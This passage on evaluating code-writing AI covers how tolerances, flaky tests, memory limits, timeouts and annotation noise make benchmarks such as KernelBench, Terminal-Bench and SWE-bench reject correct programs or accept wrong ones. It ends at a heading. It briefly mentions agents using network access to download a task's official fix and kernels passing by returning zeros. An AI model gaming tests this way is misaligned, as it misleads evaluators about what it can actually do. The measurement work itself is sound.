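A tolerance much smaller than 1% can reject correct code, as one KernelBench task shows. The task multiplies two matrices, and each of the 65,536 output entries is a sum of 131,072 products. If a kernel adds the products one after another in single precision and the rounding errors behave randomly, a typical entry will be off by roughly 0.002. Most entries are in the hundreds, but about 2% lie between −10 and 10. With the absolute and relative tolerances both at 10⁻⁴, those entries may be off by at most 0.0011, so this correct kernel would almost certainly fail. At 10⁻² it would very probably pass.

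*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a tolerance of 10⁻³ for single precision. At that tolerance, at least one of GPT-5.5's five attempts passed on 99 of the 100 single-operation tasks. False rejection can therefore have made the model fail at most one of these tasks, though the test may still have rejected some correct attempts.

A loose tolerance can let incorrect code pass. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, re-examined KernelBench, it removed 43 tasks. One criterion for removal was that a task's outputs were within the 10⁻² tolerance of zero, so a kernel that returned only zeros could pass. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* then repaired many tasks, including some that multiplied their inputs by factors that shrank the outputs almost to zero.

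For some kernels, no fixed tolerance works well. *MKEvolve* (2026) tested an attention block, a standard component of language models, in bfloat16. An absolute tolerance of 10⁻³ rejected every correct output, and 10⁻² missed two of five inserted bugs. Shi measured the smallest tolerance that would accept every correct run of a normalization kernel. It was 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows of nearly identical or tiny values, where the kernel divides by a number close to zero. A tolerance large enough for those rows is therefore 20 times larger than ordinary inputs need.

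Shi also found that PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct runs of kernels from Liger, a public library. Often the error was in the reference. In one case the kernel returned 0.00146484 and a high-precision calculation gave 0.00146491, but the bfloat16 reference gave 0.0018158. The difference between kernel and reference was about nine times the allowance, so the test rejected the kernel even though it was more accurate than the reference. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations, had a similar problem with a reference that solves equations step by step and stops once the remaining error is small. This early stopping, rather than rounding, caused almost all the difference between the reference and two submissions.

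Developers often respond to such failures by loosening the test. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosen tests about 2.5 times as often as they tighten them. One test in the Liger library has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. A test in the vLLM library set both its absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5 and checked few of the outputs, so it missed a kernel that read from the wrong place in memory.

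### Fitting the tolerance to the calculation

In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) set each tolerance from the errors observed when running correct kernels. For one attention kernel, this justified a tolerance 2,184 times tighter than the hand-picked one. Shah and Shrestha report that, overall, the tests with calibrated tolerances caught 82.4% of faulty cases, up from 73.2%, but wrongly rejected 20 of 1,882 correct ones, up from none. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use, but a false rejection rate of 1% per test would often make a large suite reject correct code.

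One can also calculate the tolerance. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of code optimization, raises the absolute tolerance to at least

ε · √ℓ · (largest entry of the reference output),

where ε is the gap between 1 and the next number in the format used for adding, and ℓ is the length of the sum. The square root reflects the tendency of random rounding errors to cancel in part. For the long matrix product above, this gives about 0.07, comfortably more than the expected error of 0.002. If ε · √ℓ reaches the relative tolerance, the benchmark usually declares the configuration ungradeable instead of failing the program. When its makers corrupted correct outputs in 17 ways, the tolerance still accepted at most 2.1% of the wrong outputs on one track and 7.0% on the other.

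Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error allowance for each output element from the actual input and a list of the places where a kernel may round. On each of two graphics processors, it rejected none of 33,960 correct runs. On one of them, it caught 116 of 124 deliberately broken kernels, while four fixed rules each caught between 59 and 83. But someone has to write the list for every kernel, and the guarantee holds only if the assumptions about rounding and hardware are correct.

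### Wrong answers inside the tolerance

Shah and Shrestha found that KernelBench's usual test accepted 1,487 of 2,638 machine-written kernels that their stricter verifier rejected, and rejected 14 that the verifier accepted. These counts don't measure the effect of the tolerance alone, since the verifier also tried other input sizes and inputs containing infinities.

In an audit, Xin gave four checkers answers that were wrong by exactly one. Three rejected all of them. The fourth compares strings, then compares numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and finally tries algebra. It rejected all the wrong answers when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more.

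The jump occurs because an error of 1 is a relative error of 1/b, which is more than 10⁻⁴ when *b* is below 10,000 and at most 10⁻⁴ otherwise. So 10,001 passes when the correct answer is 10,000, even if the problem asks for a number of people. The checker accepted 16% of the 1,287 off-by-one answers, but that rate depends mostly on how many large reference answers were in the sample. The checker made no mistakes on correct answers when it returned a verdict, so testing only for false rejection would not have revealed the fault.

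Tests can simply compare whole-number answers exactly, as Liu and colleagues do for HumanEval, and keep the tolerance for results that a program has to round. Fixing the test is harder when the right answer is a measurement. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of radiation-dose calculations, widened one tolerance from 1% to 2% because rounding the distances could alone change the dose by up to 1%. In another calculation, the final-answer check never detected the omission of either of two required correction factors, because their effect on the result was too small.

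## Terminal-Bench and repeated runs: flaky tests, timeouts and changing environments

A test with the right expected output and a sensible tolerance can still reject a correct program if something outside the program goes wrong. A server may start slowly, the machine may run out of memory, or a package may have changed since the author wrote the test. These problems are worse for agents, language models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. An agent depends on the machine both while it writes the program and when the tests run.

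### Why tests are flaky

Software engineers studied flaky tests long before language models wrote much code. In 2014, Luo, Hariri and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, searched the change histories of the Apache Software Foundation's projects for messages containing "intermit" or "flak". They found 1,129 changes, of which 486 probably fixed distinct flaky tests. They read 201 of those in detail and could identify the cause in 161. These are six of their ten causes:

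| Cause | What goes wrong | Fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asynchronous waiting | The test checks a result before background work has finished | 74 |
| Concurrency | Threads use the same data in an unpredictable order | 32 |
| Test order | A test relies on files or data that another test leaves behind | 19 |
| Network | A connection is slow or fails | 10 |
| Time | The result depends on the clock | 5 |
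| Randomness | The test doesn't allow for every random value | 4 |

Floating-point arithmetic accounted for only three.

One of the 74 waiting faults was in HBase, a database. In simplified Python, the test did this:

```python
server.start()
time.sleep(2)
assert server.is_online()
```

If the server needs 2.1 seconds, the test fails even though nothing is wrong with the server. The developers replaced the fixed pause with a call that waits until the server responds, with a 180-second timeout. This is usually faster too, because the test continues as soon as the server is ready.

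Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) found that asynchronous waiting was also the most common cause of flaky tests in proprietary projects at Microsoft. Luo and colleagues report that 78% of the flaky tests were flaky when first written, so benchmark developers could catch many by running each new test repeatedly before release.

Google's test system recorded an average of 1.6 million failures a day over 15 months, and flaky tests caused about 73,000 of them, or 4.56%, according to figures Google gave Luo and colleagues. Google (2016) reported that about 1.5% of all its test runs gave a flaky result. These figures don't conflict, because the first is a share of failures and the second is a share of runs. The rate also depends heavily on what a test uses. In another count, Google found that 1.65% of all its tests were flaky, but 25.46% of those that used an Android emulator were.

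Language models now write many tests. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared 179,732 test files written by coding agents with 24,941 written by people. They counted code patterns that often lead to flakiness, such as fixed pauses, random values and reading from files, and found 0.41 per file for agents and 0.30 for people. They did not run the tests, though, and a test that reads a file may be stable, so this is weak evidence that agents' tests fail at random more often than people's.

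### What reruns repair

Suppose a suite has 50 independent tests and each one fails a correct program 0.5% of the time. The program passes all of them with probability 0.995 to the power of 50, which is about 78%, so the suite rejects it about 22% of the time.

Rerunning the tests might fix this fault, though it wouldn't fix a wrong answer key. If the grader runs the whole suite three times and accepts a program that passes at least once, a correct program is rejected only when all three runs fail, which has a probability of 0.22 cubed, or about 1%. Rerunning only the failed tests works even better, because the chance that any of the 50 tests fails three times in a row is about 1 in 160,000. Google used a similar rule, rerunning a failed test ten times and labeling it flaky if it passed once.

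But some wrong programs also fail only intermittently, for example because two threads occasionally overwrite each other's data. The table gives the chance that the grader accepts each program. For the wrong programs, it counts only failures caused by the bug, not those caused by flaky tests.

| Program | One run | Any pass in three | At least two passes in three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 78% | 99% | 87% |
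| Wrong, fails half the time | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| Wrong, fails nine times in ten | 10% | 27% | 3% |

Accepting a program if it passes any run nearly eliminates false rejection but makes false acceptance much more likely. Requiring two passes is a compromise, but not obviously a good one here, because it still rejects one in eight correct programs.

Intermittent bugs in the program are a fairly common cause of flaky tests. Luo and colleagues found that 24% of the fixes for flaky tests changed the program under test, and 94% of those changes corrected a real bug. So in nearly a quarter of cases, at least some of the test's failures were correct. When a reader asked how often this happened at Google, the company replied that it kept no accurate count.

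The calculation for reruns also assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. A machine that is overloaded now will probably still be overloaded a minute later, and a test that needs a website that has shut down will fail in all three runs. If the 22% of correct programs that were rejected all hit problems that lasted through all three runs, reruns would recover none of them. Repeating the run later or on a different machine helps. Dependence between the tests, by contrast, lowers the rate of false rejection. If all 50 tests use one server and fail only when it doesn't start, which happens 0.5% of the time, the suite rejects 0.5% of correct programs instead of 22%.

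### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, such as compiling old software or configuring a web server. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. Each comes with instructions, a reference solution, tests and a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs). Each also limits the agent's time, memory and processor capacity.

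Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic traced the difference to how its computers enforced memory limits. They guaranteed each container its specified memory but killed it as soon as it used more, so a brief spike could end an attempt that was going well. The leaderboard ran on a service that tolerated such spikes.

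Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six settings, from strict enforcement of the specified resources to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, tasks and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and passes commands back and forth). Scores were 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01). These are the error rates at three of the settings:

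| Resources | Infrastructure errors |
| --- | --- |
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% |
| No cap | 0.5% |

The intermediate setting suggests that few of the 6 points came from strict limits killing correct work. Between strict enforcement and three times the specification, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the change in scores was small enough to be noise (p = 0.40). In a sense the limit wrongly killed the attempts that crashed, but Anthropic looked at them and found that most would have failed anyway.

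Above three times the specification, the errors fell by another 1.6 points while scores rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the gain to strategies that work only with plenty of memory. In the task `bn-fit-modify`, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install a set of large data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the AI model has written any of the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

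Failing the first group isn't false rejection if the memory limit is a deliberate part of the task, because these models never produced a correct program within it, and more memory would make the task easier. A kill caused by a momentary spike is false rejection, because the same approach would have fitted within the limit on another run. Anthropic's remedy is to specify a guaranteed amount of memory for each task and a higher limit at which the container is killed, chosen so that scores at the two are within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the specification met that condition.

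The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. On Terminal-Bench, the effect was in the same direction for other Claude models, but its size varied. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism unless the configurations match.

### Repairs to 28 tasks

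More memory doesn't help when the tests are wrong. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that 28 (31%) needed repair. Before release, the tasks had been through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat the tests.

In the audit, one agent collected each task's files, records of earlier attempts and complaints from users. A second looked for defects and proposed a repair, and a third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution. Human maintainers decided what to change. Compared with the final list of repairs, the agents' flags had a precision of 57.1% and found 71.4% of the defective tasks, which works out at 35 flagged tasks, 20 of them on the list. So the human review was necessary. (The agents had also helped to compile the list, which probably flatters them.)

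Sixteen of the 28 tasks had instructions that disagreed with the tests. Twelve had drifted, meaning a package, website or other outside dependency changed after release. Eight had unsuitable environments or resources, a kind of fault OpenAI also found when it screened SWE-bench in 2024. Some tasks had more than one defect. In the release note for the repaired version, 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) counts nine drifted tasks instead of twelve, so the categories seem a little fluid.

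Five tasks account for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks:

| Task | What the repair changed | Passed in 2.0 | Passed in 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, tests, time, memory, processors | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions, memory | 15.0% | 66.7% |
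| sam-cell-seg | Instructions, tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |

The two polyglot tasks, which ask for a single file that works in two programming languages, are the clearest cases of false rejection. Only the tests changed, so the agents presumably wrote equally good programs both times. If the new tests are right, about 80% of attempts at the first task were correct, but the old tests accepted only 5% of all attempts, so they rejected about 94% of the correct ones. That false rejection rate is as high as those of the worst test suites in CodeContests.

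The other three are harder to interpret. Buchanan and colleagues say that the repairs to all five centred on the tests, and that agents had often been producing valid solutions. But their own breakdown shows that the repair to `torch-tensor-parallelism` changed the instructions and the memory, not the tests. Part of that gain may come from agents working differently with clearer instructions or more memory. The same is true of `caffe-cifar-10`, where almost everything changed at once.

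Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The largest fall was in `overfull-hbox`, from 53.3% to 36.7%. A broken environment had left the task's tests with nothing to compare against, so they had been accepting wrong outputs.

Across 19 combinations of model and harness, the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points, though the two weakest combinations, both below 40%, lost ground. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order) and no entry moving more than three places. Nineteen of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve, so repairing them mainly helped strong agents. This fits the table of 200 programs, where false rejection lowers a good model's score more than a bad one's. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4%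 on the repaired version, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. That leaves less than 13 points to gain, so a fault that lowered scores by 12 points would hide most of the remaining differences between the best models.

When instructions and tests disagree, a maintainer can change either one. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that had published its own repairs earlier, usually rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often loosens the tests to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues prefer this because adding the tests' requirements to the instructions can give away part of the answer. Loosening the tests also stays closer to the original task, but it isn't always practical. In `query-optimize`, the tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, byte for byte. The instructions had left this out, and the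 repair added it.

Drift needs continual attention because packages keep changing after each repair. The maintainers remove outside dependencies where they can and otherwise pin their versions. They also rerun the reference solution to catch any change that breaks it, but a single rerun can miss a flaky test. When Buchanan and colleagues tried their method on 34 tasks from another collection, it missed a task whose grading varied from run to run, which a human reviewer found.

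### Timeouts for agents

An agent's time limit covers everything it does, including waiting for the model to generate text, so it is a poor measure of how fast the finished program runs. Buchanan and colleagues ran version 2.1 and excluded about 27% of all attempts because of crashes and other infrastructure failures. Among the remaining attempts, more than half of the failures ended in a timeout, and the share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The tests still graded the work that timed-out agents left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed.

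Some agents got up to 32 times the usual time limit, to test how much time affected their scores. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard one. The longer limit closed that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it reduced the gap from 30 points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore due to speed.

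Whether speed should count is for the benchmark's makers to decide, and Terminal-Bench has shifted its position. In Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the team explained why it had withdrawn the score of a company, OpenBlock Labs, that had set every limit to 30 minutes when most tasks allowed five. It argued that time is part of a task's difficulty, as in an exam. (The company resubmitted with the right limits and still came first.)

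For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method instead. The team ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processor capacity than they needed, then chose settings that no longer affected the scores. Every task now gives the agent up to eight hours, a limit that leading models rarely or never reach. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the model's permitted length. The team did not publish the new memory and processor settings in its announcement, but did report that Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

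Version 4.0 also fixed 19 tasks, some of them flaky, and removed eight. The benchmark's version numbers now show how a change affects old results. A new first digit means agents must attempt the tasks again, a new second digit means the old attempts only need regrading, and a new third digit means the old scores remain valid. Loosening a test changes the second digit, so agents that the old test wrongly rejected can regain their points without a new run.

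### Time limits for programs

A timeout can be a fair reason to reject code when the limit applies to the finished program's running time. Contest problems, for example, state the maximum input size and running time, and the contestant has to find an algorithm that is fast enough. A program that gets every answer right but exceeds the time limit does not meet the requirements.

The trouble starts when the author sets the limit with one programming language in mind and the grader applies it to another. Suppose a good algorithm for some problem takes 100 million simple steps and a poor one takes 10 billion. Suppose also that C++ performs 500 million such steps per second and Python 10 million. (The speeds are invented, but a ratio of this order is common for plain loops.)

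| Algorithm | C++ | Python |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Poor | 20 seconds | 1,000 seconds |

An author who times a C++ reference solution at 0.2 seconds might set a limit of 1 second. That is generous for C++, but it rejects the good algorithm written in Python. Raising the limit to 50 seconds for both languages accepts the good Python program, but also the poor C++ one. Separate limits of 1 second for C++ and 50 seconds for Python accept the good program and reject the poor one in each language. A simpler rule is to allow a multiple of the reference solution's running time, as EvalPlus does, but with a separate reference solution for each language.

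A timeout is harder to justify if the task statement doesn't mention speed. The limit should then be long enough for any reasonable method, and the inputs small enough for a simple method to finish. A tight limit on a large input would add an unstated requirement.

### Regrading old patches

The Terminal-Bench repairs show that environments change, but agents wrote new programs for each version. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, kept the programs fixed and changed only the conditions of grading. They used patches, which are sets of edits to an existing codebase, that official graders had already accepted. (An accepted patch isn't necessarily correct, but if a grader accepts a patch in one environment and rejects it in another, at least one of the verdicts is wrong.)

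Ding and colleagues first tested whether correct patches fail when graded without network access. Graders have good reasons to turn access off, because packages on the internet change and agents have used a connection to download the official fix. But some projects written in the Go language download modules, which are packages of other people's code, while the tests run. The experiment took accepted patches for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long repository tasks, and regraded them with its offline option. All 281 usable patches still passed.

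This result is weak evidence, because the offline option changed nothing for 222 of the patches and so could not have made them fail. Only 59 patches, all in Go, tested its effect. If the true rejection rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no rejections in 59 independent patches would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 59. This falls to 5% when *p* is 4.95%, so a rate of 3% or 4% remains quite possible. Ruling out 3% at the same 5% threshold would have taken 99 patches without a rejection. An extension to 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive, because the reference patch for one of them crashed in one of its three normal runs.

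Some graders stay offline but store the modules that the reference solution needs, and this arrangement did reject accepted patches. Ding and colleagues rebuilt such a store for 11 tasks in which the reference solution changes a Go module. The reference passed on all 11, so the usual check on a new grader would have found no fault. But six of 15 accepted patches failed, on three of the tasks. In one task, patches from three models each needed a version of the semver module that the reference didn't use, and they couldn't get it without a network or a stored copy. All six patches passed again once Ding and colleagues supplied the missing modules.

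This is also an over-specific test, since the environment requires the package that the reference solution uses. Ding and colleagues chose tasks that were likely to show the problem, so the 40% rate doesn't apply to SWE-bench Pro as a whole. The store rejected nothing on the five tasks of this kind in their main sample and its extension.

In their second experiment, Ding and colleagues tested whether verdicts were stable by regrading 1,929 archived patches from the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system rewrites its own coding agent and selects versions by their results on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench. They regraded each patch three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one. With four cores, only two patches, both for the same problem, got different verdicts between runs. The quarter-core runs changed the majority verdict only for those two patches.

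Disagreement with the original record was more common. For 23 patches (1.19%), all six reruns gave the opposite of the archived verdict. Seven of these followed a revision of the list of required tests, and nine involved tests that fetch a web address, which the offline reruns couldn't reach. The other seven, all for one Django problem, had no identified cause and did not recur on a second machine. When Ding and colleagues used newly rebuilt containers, 16 majority verdicts changed. The same version of the agent still scored highest despite all these changes, but it had led by 13 problems, and a closer comparison might have ended differently.

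This evidence suggests that a changed environment is a bigger threat than random failure, at least for SWE-bench Verified. Rerunning a test three times in the same container doesn't fix problems caused by a changed environment. But the sample covers only three codebases, and the tests in Terminal-Bench or in a project with many servers could easily be less stable.

### The model's own variation

A model's score also changes from run to run because the model writes different programs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word) ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage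 points. One model, DeepSWE-preview, scored anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4% under identical settings.

Results still varied between runs with the temperature set to zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly. Small rounding differences in the computers that run the model can change a word, and the attempts then diverge, often within the first few percent of their text.

This variation differs from false rejection because a model can fix a bug in one run and fail to fix it in the next, and the tests can be right both times. Grading the same patch repeatedly reveals flaky tests, while having the model attempt the problem repeatedly shows the combined variation from the model and the tests. Ding and colleagues found two unstable patches in 1,929. At that rate, flakiness would affect about half a problem in a run of 500, or 0.1 points. The two studies used different models and machines,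 but the spread is so much larger than 0.1 points that flaky tests probably explain very little of it.

The spread is also about what chance would produce. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a model had a 34.4% chance of solving each of 500 problems, its scores would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Real problems differ in difficulty, and scores vary less when a model always solves some and never solves others. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard deviation from 1.5 points to about 0.5, but it would not help when tests reject a correct patch every time.

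## SWE-bench in 2024: what 93 developers found in its tests

Many SWE-bench tests can reject a correct patch on every run, even in a stable environment, because programmers wrote them to accompany one particular change to a project. SWE-bench reuses them to grade every other solution to the same problem.

### From pull request to task

SWE-bench draws on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. The project's maintainers review the pull request, may ask for changes, and merge it into the project if they approve.

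In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into tasks automatically. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. A script then made the changes to test files into hidden tests and the remaining changes into the reference solution, which SWE-bench calls the gold patch. An agent gets the issue text and the codebase from before the fix.

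To find out which tests were useful for grading, Jimenez and colleagues ran them before and after applying the reference solution:

| Before | After | Use in grading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass test, to check that a patch resolves the issue |
| Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass test, to check that a patch breaks nothing else |
| Either | Fails | None |

SWE-bench dropped every task that had no fail-to-pass test or that would not install and run, which left 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and a patch has to pass all of a task's tests.

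This procedure confirms that the reference solution passes, but it does not test any other solution. Jimenez and colleagues list the freedom to solve a task in different ways as one of the benchmark's strengths, but whether the tests allow that depends on how the original programmer wrote them. That programmer already knew the fix and wanted to confirm that it worked and catch later changes that broke it. Checking the exact text of a new error message is a natural way to do this, even if the maintainers only settled on the text during review. It does no harm inside the project, where only one solution has to pass.

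Jimenez and colleagues foresaw part of the problem. The name of a new function is usually arbitrary, so they removed tasks whose tests, run before the fix, produced an ImportError or AttributeError. Python raises these errors when code tries to import or access something that doesn't exist. The filter missed some cases, including the pylint test that imports `get_annotation`. It also can't detect a test that requires a message the issue doesn't state, because such a test fails before the fix, just as a good fail-to-pass test does. Someone has to read the issue to tell them apart.

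At first, models were too weak for such faults to show in the scores. Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By August 2024 the best agents were solving 20%, and OpenAI had found tasks that looked hard or impossible to solve.

### An unstated warning and a clear bug

One of those tasks is scikit-learn-14520, from a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user points out that a function's `copy` option does nothing because the code always uses `copy=False`, then asks whether they have missed something.

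A solver could reasonably make the option work by replacing the fixed value with the user's choice. The maintainers decided instead to keep ignoring the option and to warn users that it would disappear. This is the hidden test, simplified and with the message cut short:

```python
msg = "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22. ..."
with pytest.warns(DeprecationWarning, match=msg):
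    vectorizer.transform(documents, copy=True)
```

A patch that makes the option work fails this test because it gives no warning. An agent that guessed the maintainers wanted a warning would also have to match their wording, including a second sentence that names the version in which the option will be removed. The maintainers agreed on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see. OpenAI considers the task nearly impossible.

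A test can be too specific about a warning's wording even when it is fair to require the warning. Researchers at Zhejiang University give an example in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026). In django-15869, the task is to deprecate a template filter called `length_is` in Django, a web framework. A solver can be expected to add a deprecation warning, but the test also checks its exact message, which the issue doesn't give. Checking only the type of warning would fix this test, but not the one in the scikit-learn task. Nothing in that issue points to a warning, so someone would have to rewrite the issue or drop the task.

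OpenAI's example of a sound task comes from sympy, a library for algebra. The issue shows that a function called `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it uses a variable before giving it a value. The new test is one line:

```python
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

This test uses the user's own example and checks for the answer anyone would expect. A patch can initialise the variable, reorganise the function or rewrite it completely, and it will pass as long as the crash is gone and the result is right.

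### How the developers labeled the tasks

OpenAI had 93 software developers with Python experience screen 1,699 tasks, randomly sampled from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass an entry test made of 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labeled. The developers didn't have to know the 12 projects beforehand, but they got time to study each codebase.

Following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, an annotator first read the issue, without opening links or reading the discussion below it, and rated how clear it was. The annotator then read the reference solution and its tests and judged whether all reasonable solutions would pass. OpenAI told annotators to look out for function names, variable names and error messages that appear in the tests but not in the issue. Both ratings used a scale from 0 to 3:

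| Label | Issue description | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | All possible solutions pass |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible reading | Most correct solutions pass, but some unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | The issue is vague, and it is unclear what would count as success | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | The task is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

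In the instructions, scikit-learn-14520 is the example of a sample rated 2 for its description and 3 for its tests. Annotators had to explain both ratings. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix and could report any other major fault.

Three developers labeled each task separately, and OpenAI kept the highest of the three labels. It removed a task if even one developer gave a label of 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major fault.

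By this rule, OpenAI flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. It removed 68.3% in total, which left about 539 tasks. It released 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified, including as many as possible of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour.

The two kinds of flag overlap heavily. They add up to 99.4%, but OpenAI removed only 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31.1% had both. At least four in five tasks with a flagged description therefore also had flagged tests. This is expected, because a vague issue makes more solutions reasonable, and the tests are then more likely to reject one of them.

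### What the 61.1% counts

For 61.1% of tasks, at least one of three developers thought the tests might reject a reasonable solution. This is not a false rejection rate, because it counts tasks instead of patches, and the labels don't measure what share of correct patches each task's tests reject. The tests for scikit-learn-14520 would reject nearly every reasonable patch, while those of a task with label 2 might reject only one correct patch in ten. Suppose each task had the same number of correct patches and only flagged tests rejected any. The false rejection rate would be about 6% if every flagged suite rejected a tenth of them, and 61% if every flagged suite rejected all of them.

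The developers also judged the tests by reading them, without writing and running alternative patches. They rated only the fail-to-pass tests, so the figure excludes problems caused by unstable environments or by pass-to-pass tests that enforce irrelevant details.

### How far the annotators agreed

Keeping the highest of three labels makes the result very sensitive to disagreement. If each annotator had flagged 27% of the tests at random, the chance that all three would pass over a given task would be 0.73 cubed, or about 39%. OpenAI's rule would flag the other 61%, so random flagging alone could have produced the headline figure.

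The individual labels OpenAI published show that noise alone does not explain the flags. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* kept only the tasks on which all three annotators agreed whether the tests were acceptable (0 or 1) or not (2 or 3). All three found the tests unacceptable in 321 of all 1,699 annotated tasks (18.9%), almost ten times as many as random flags would produce.

Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues (*SPICE*, 2025) measured agreement on the same labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They got 0.41 for the tests, and they regard anything below 0.66 as poor.

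These two results are enough to estimate the outcome of a majority vote. About 718 tasks had split labels, and in a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs of annotators disagree. The disagreement across all pairs was therefore 718/1,699 × 2/3, or about 28%. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so chance disagreement must be about 0.28/0.59, or 48%. If annotators flag a share *p* of tasks on average, chance disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 48% when *p* is about 39%. Spread over the tasks, that many flags would give about 38% of tasks at least two flags.

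| Flags needed to count the tests as faulty | OpenAI's annotators | Random flags at 27% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of three | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| At least two of three | about 38% (estimate) | 18% |
| All three | 18.9% | 2% |

The share of tasks with faulty tests is between a fifth and three fifths, depending on how many developers must object for a task to count. Even a fifth is a lot for a benchmark that people used to compare models whose scores were a few points apart. The problem also occurs outside SWE-bench's 12 Python projects. In Multi-SWE-bench, a similar collection in seven other languages, two annotators labeled each of 2,456 candidate tasks, and both found the tests unacceptable in at least 458 (19%).

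Annotators agreed even less about the descriptions. Bhatia and colleagues give an alpha of 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. At least one of the three annotators flagged the description in 38.3% of tasks, but all three flagged it in only about 61 tasks (3.6%).

More training might not have helped much. Bhatia and colleagues applied OpenAI's rubric to 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym, with seven software engineering researchers who met at least once a week to discuss disagreements. Their weekly alpha for tests never rose above 0.39 and once fell slightly below zero. They found that annotators had trouble judging tests in projects they didn't know well. (They also write that OpenAI used a moderator to settle disagreements, but OpenAI describes only the rule of keeping the highest label.)

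A language model trained on the labels also had trouble reproducing them. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, trained the model so that it could rate thousands of new tasks. Its ratings of the tests matched the human labels for 67% of 413 validation examples. Rating every test acceptable would have matched 56%.

### Good tasks removed, bad tasks kept

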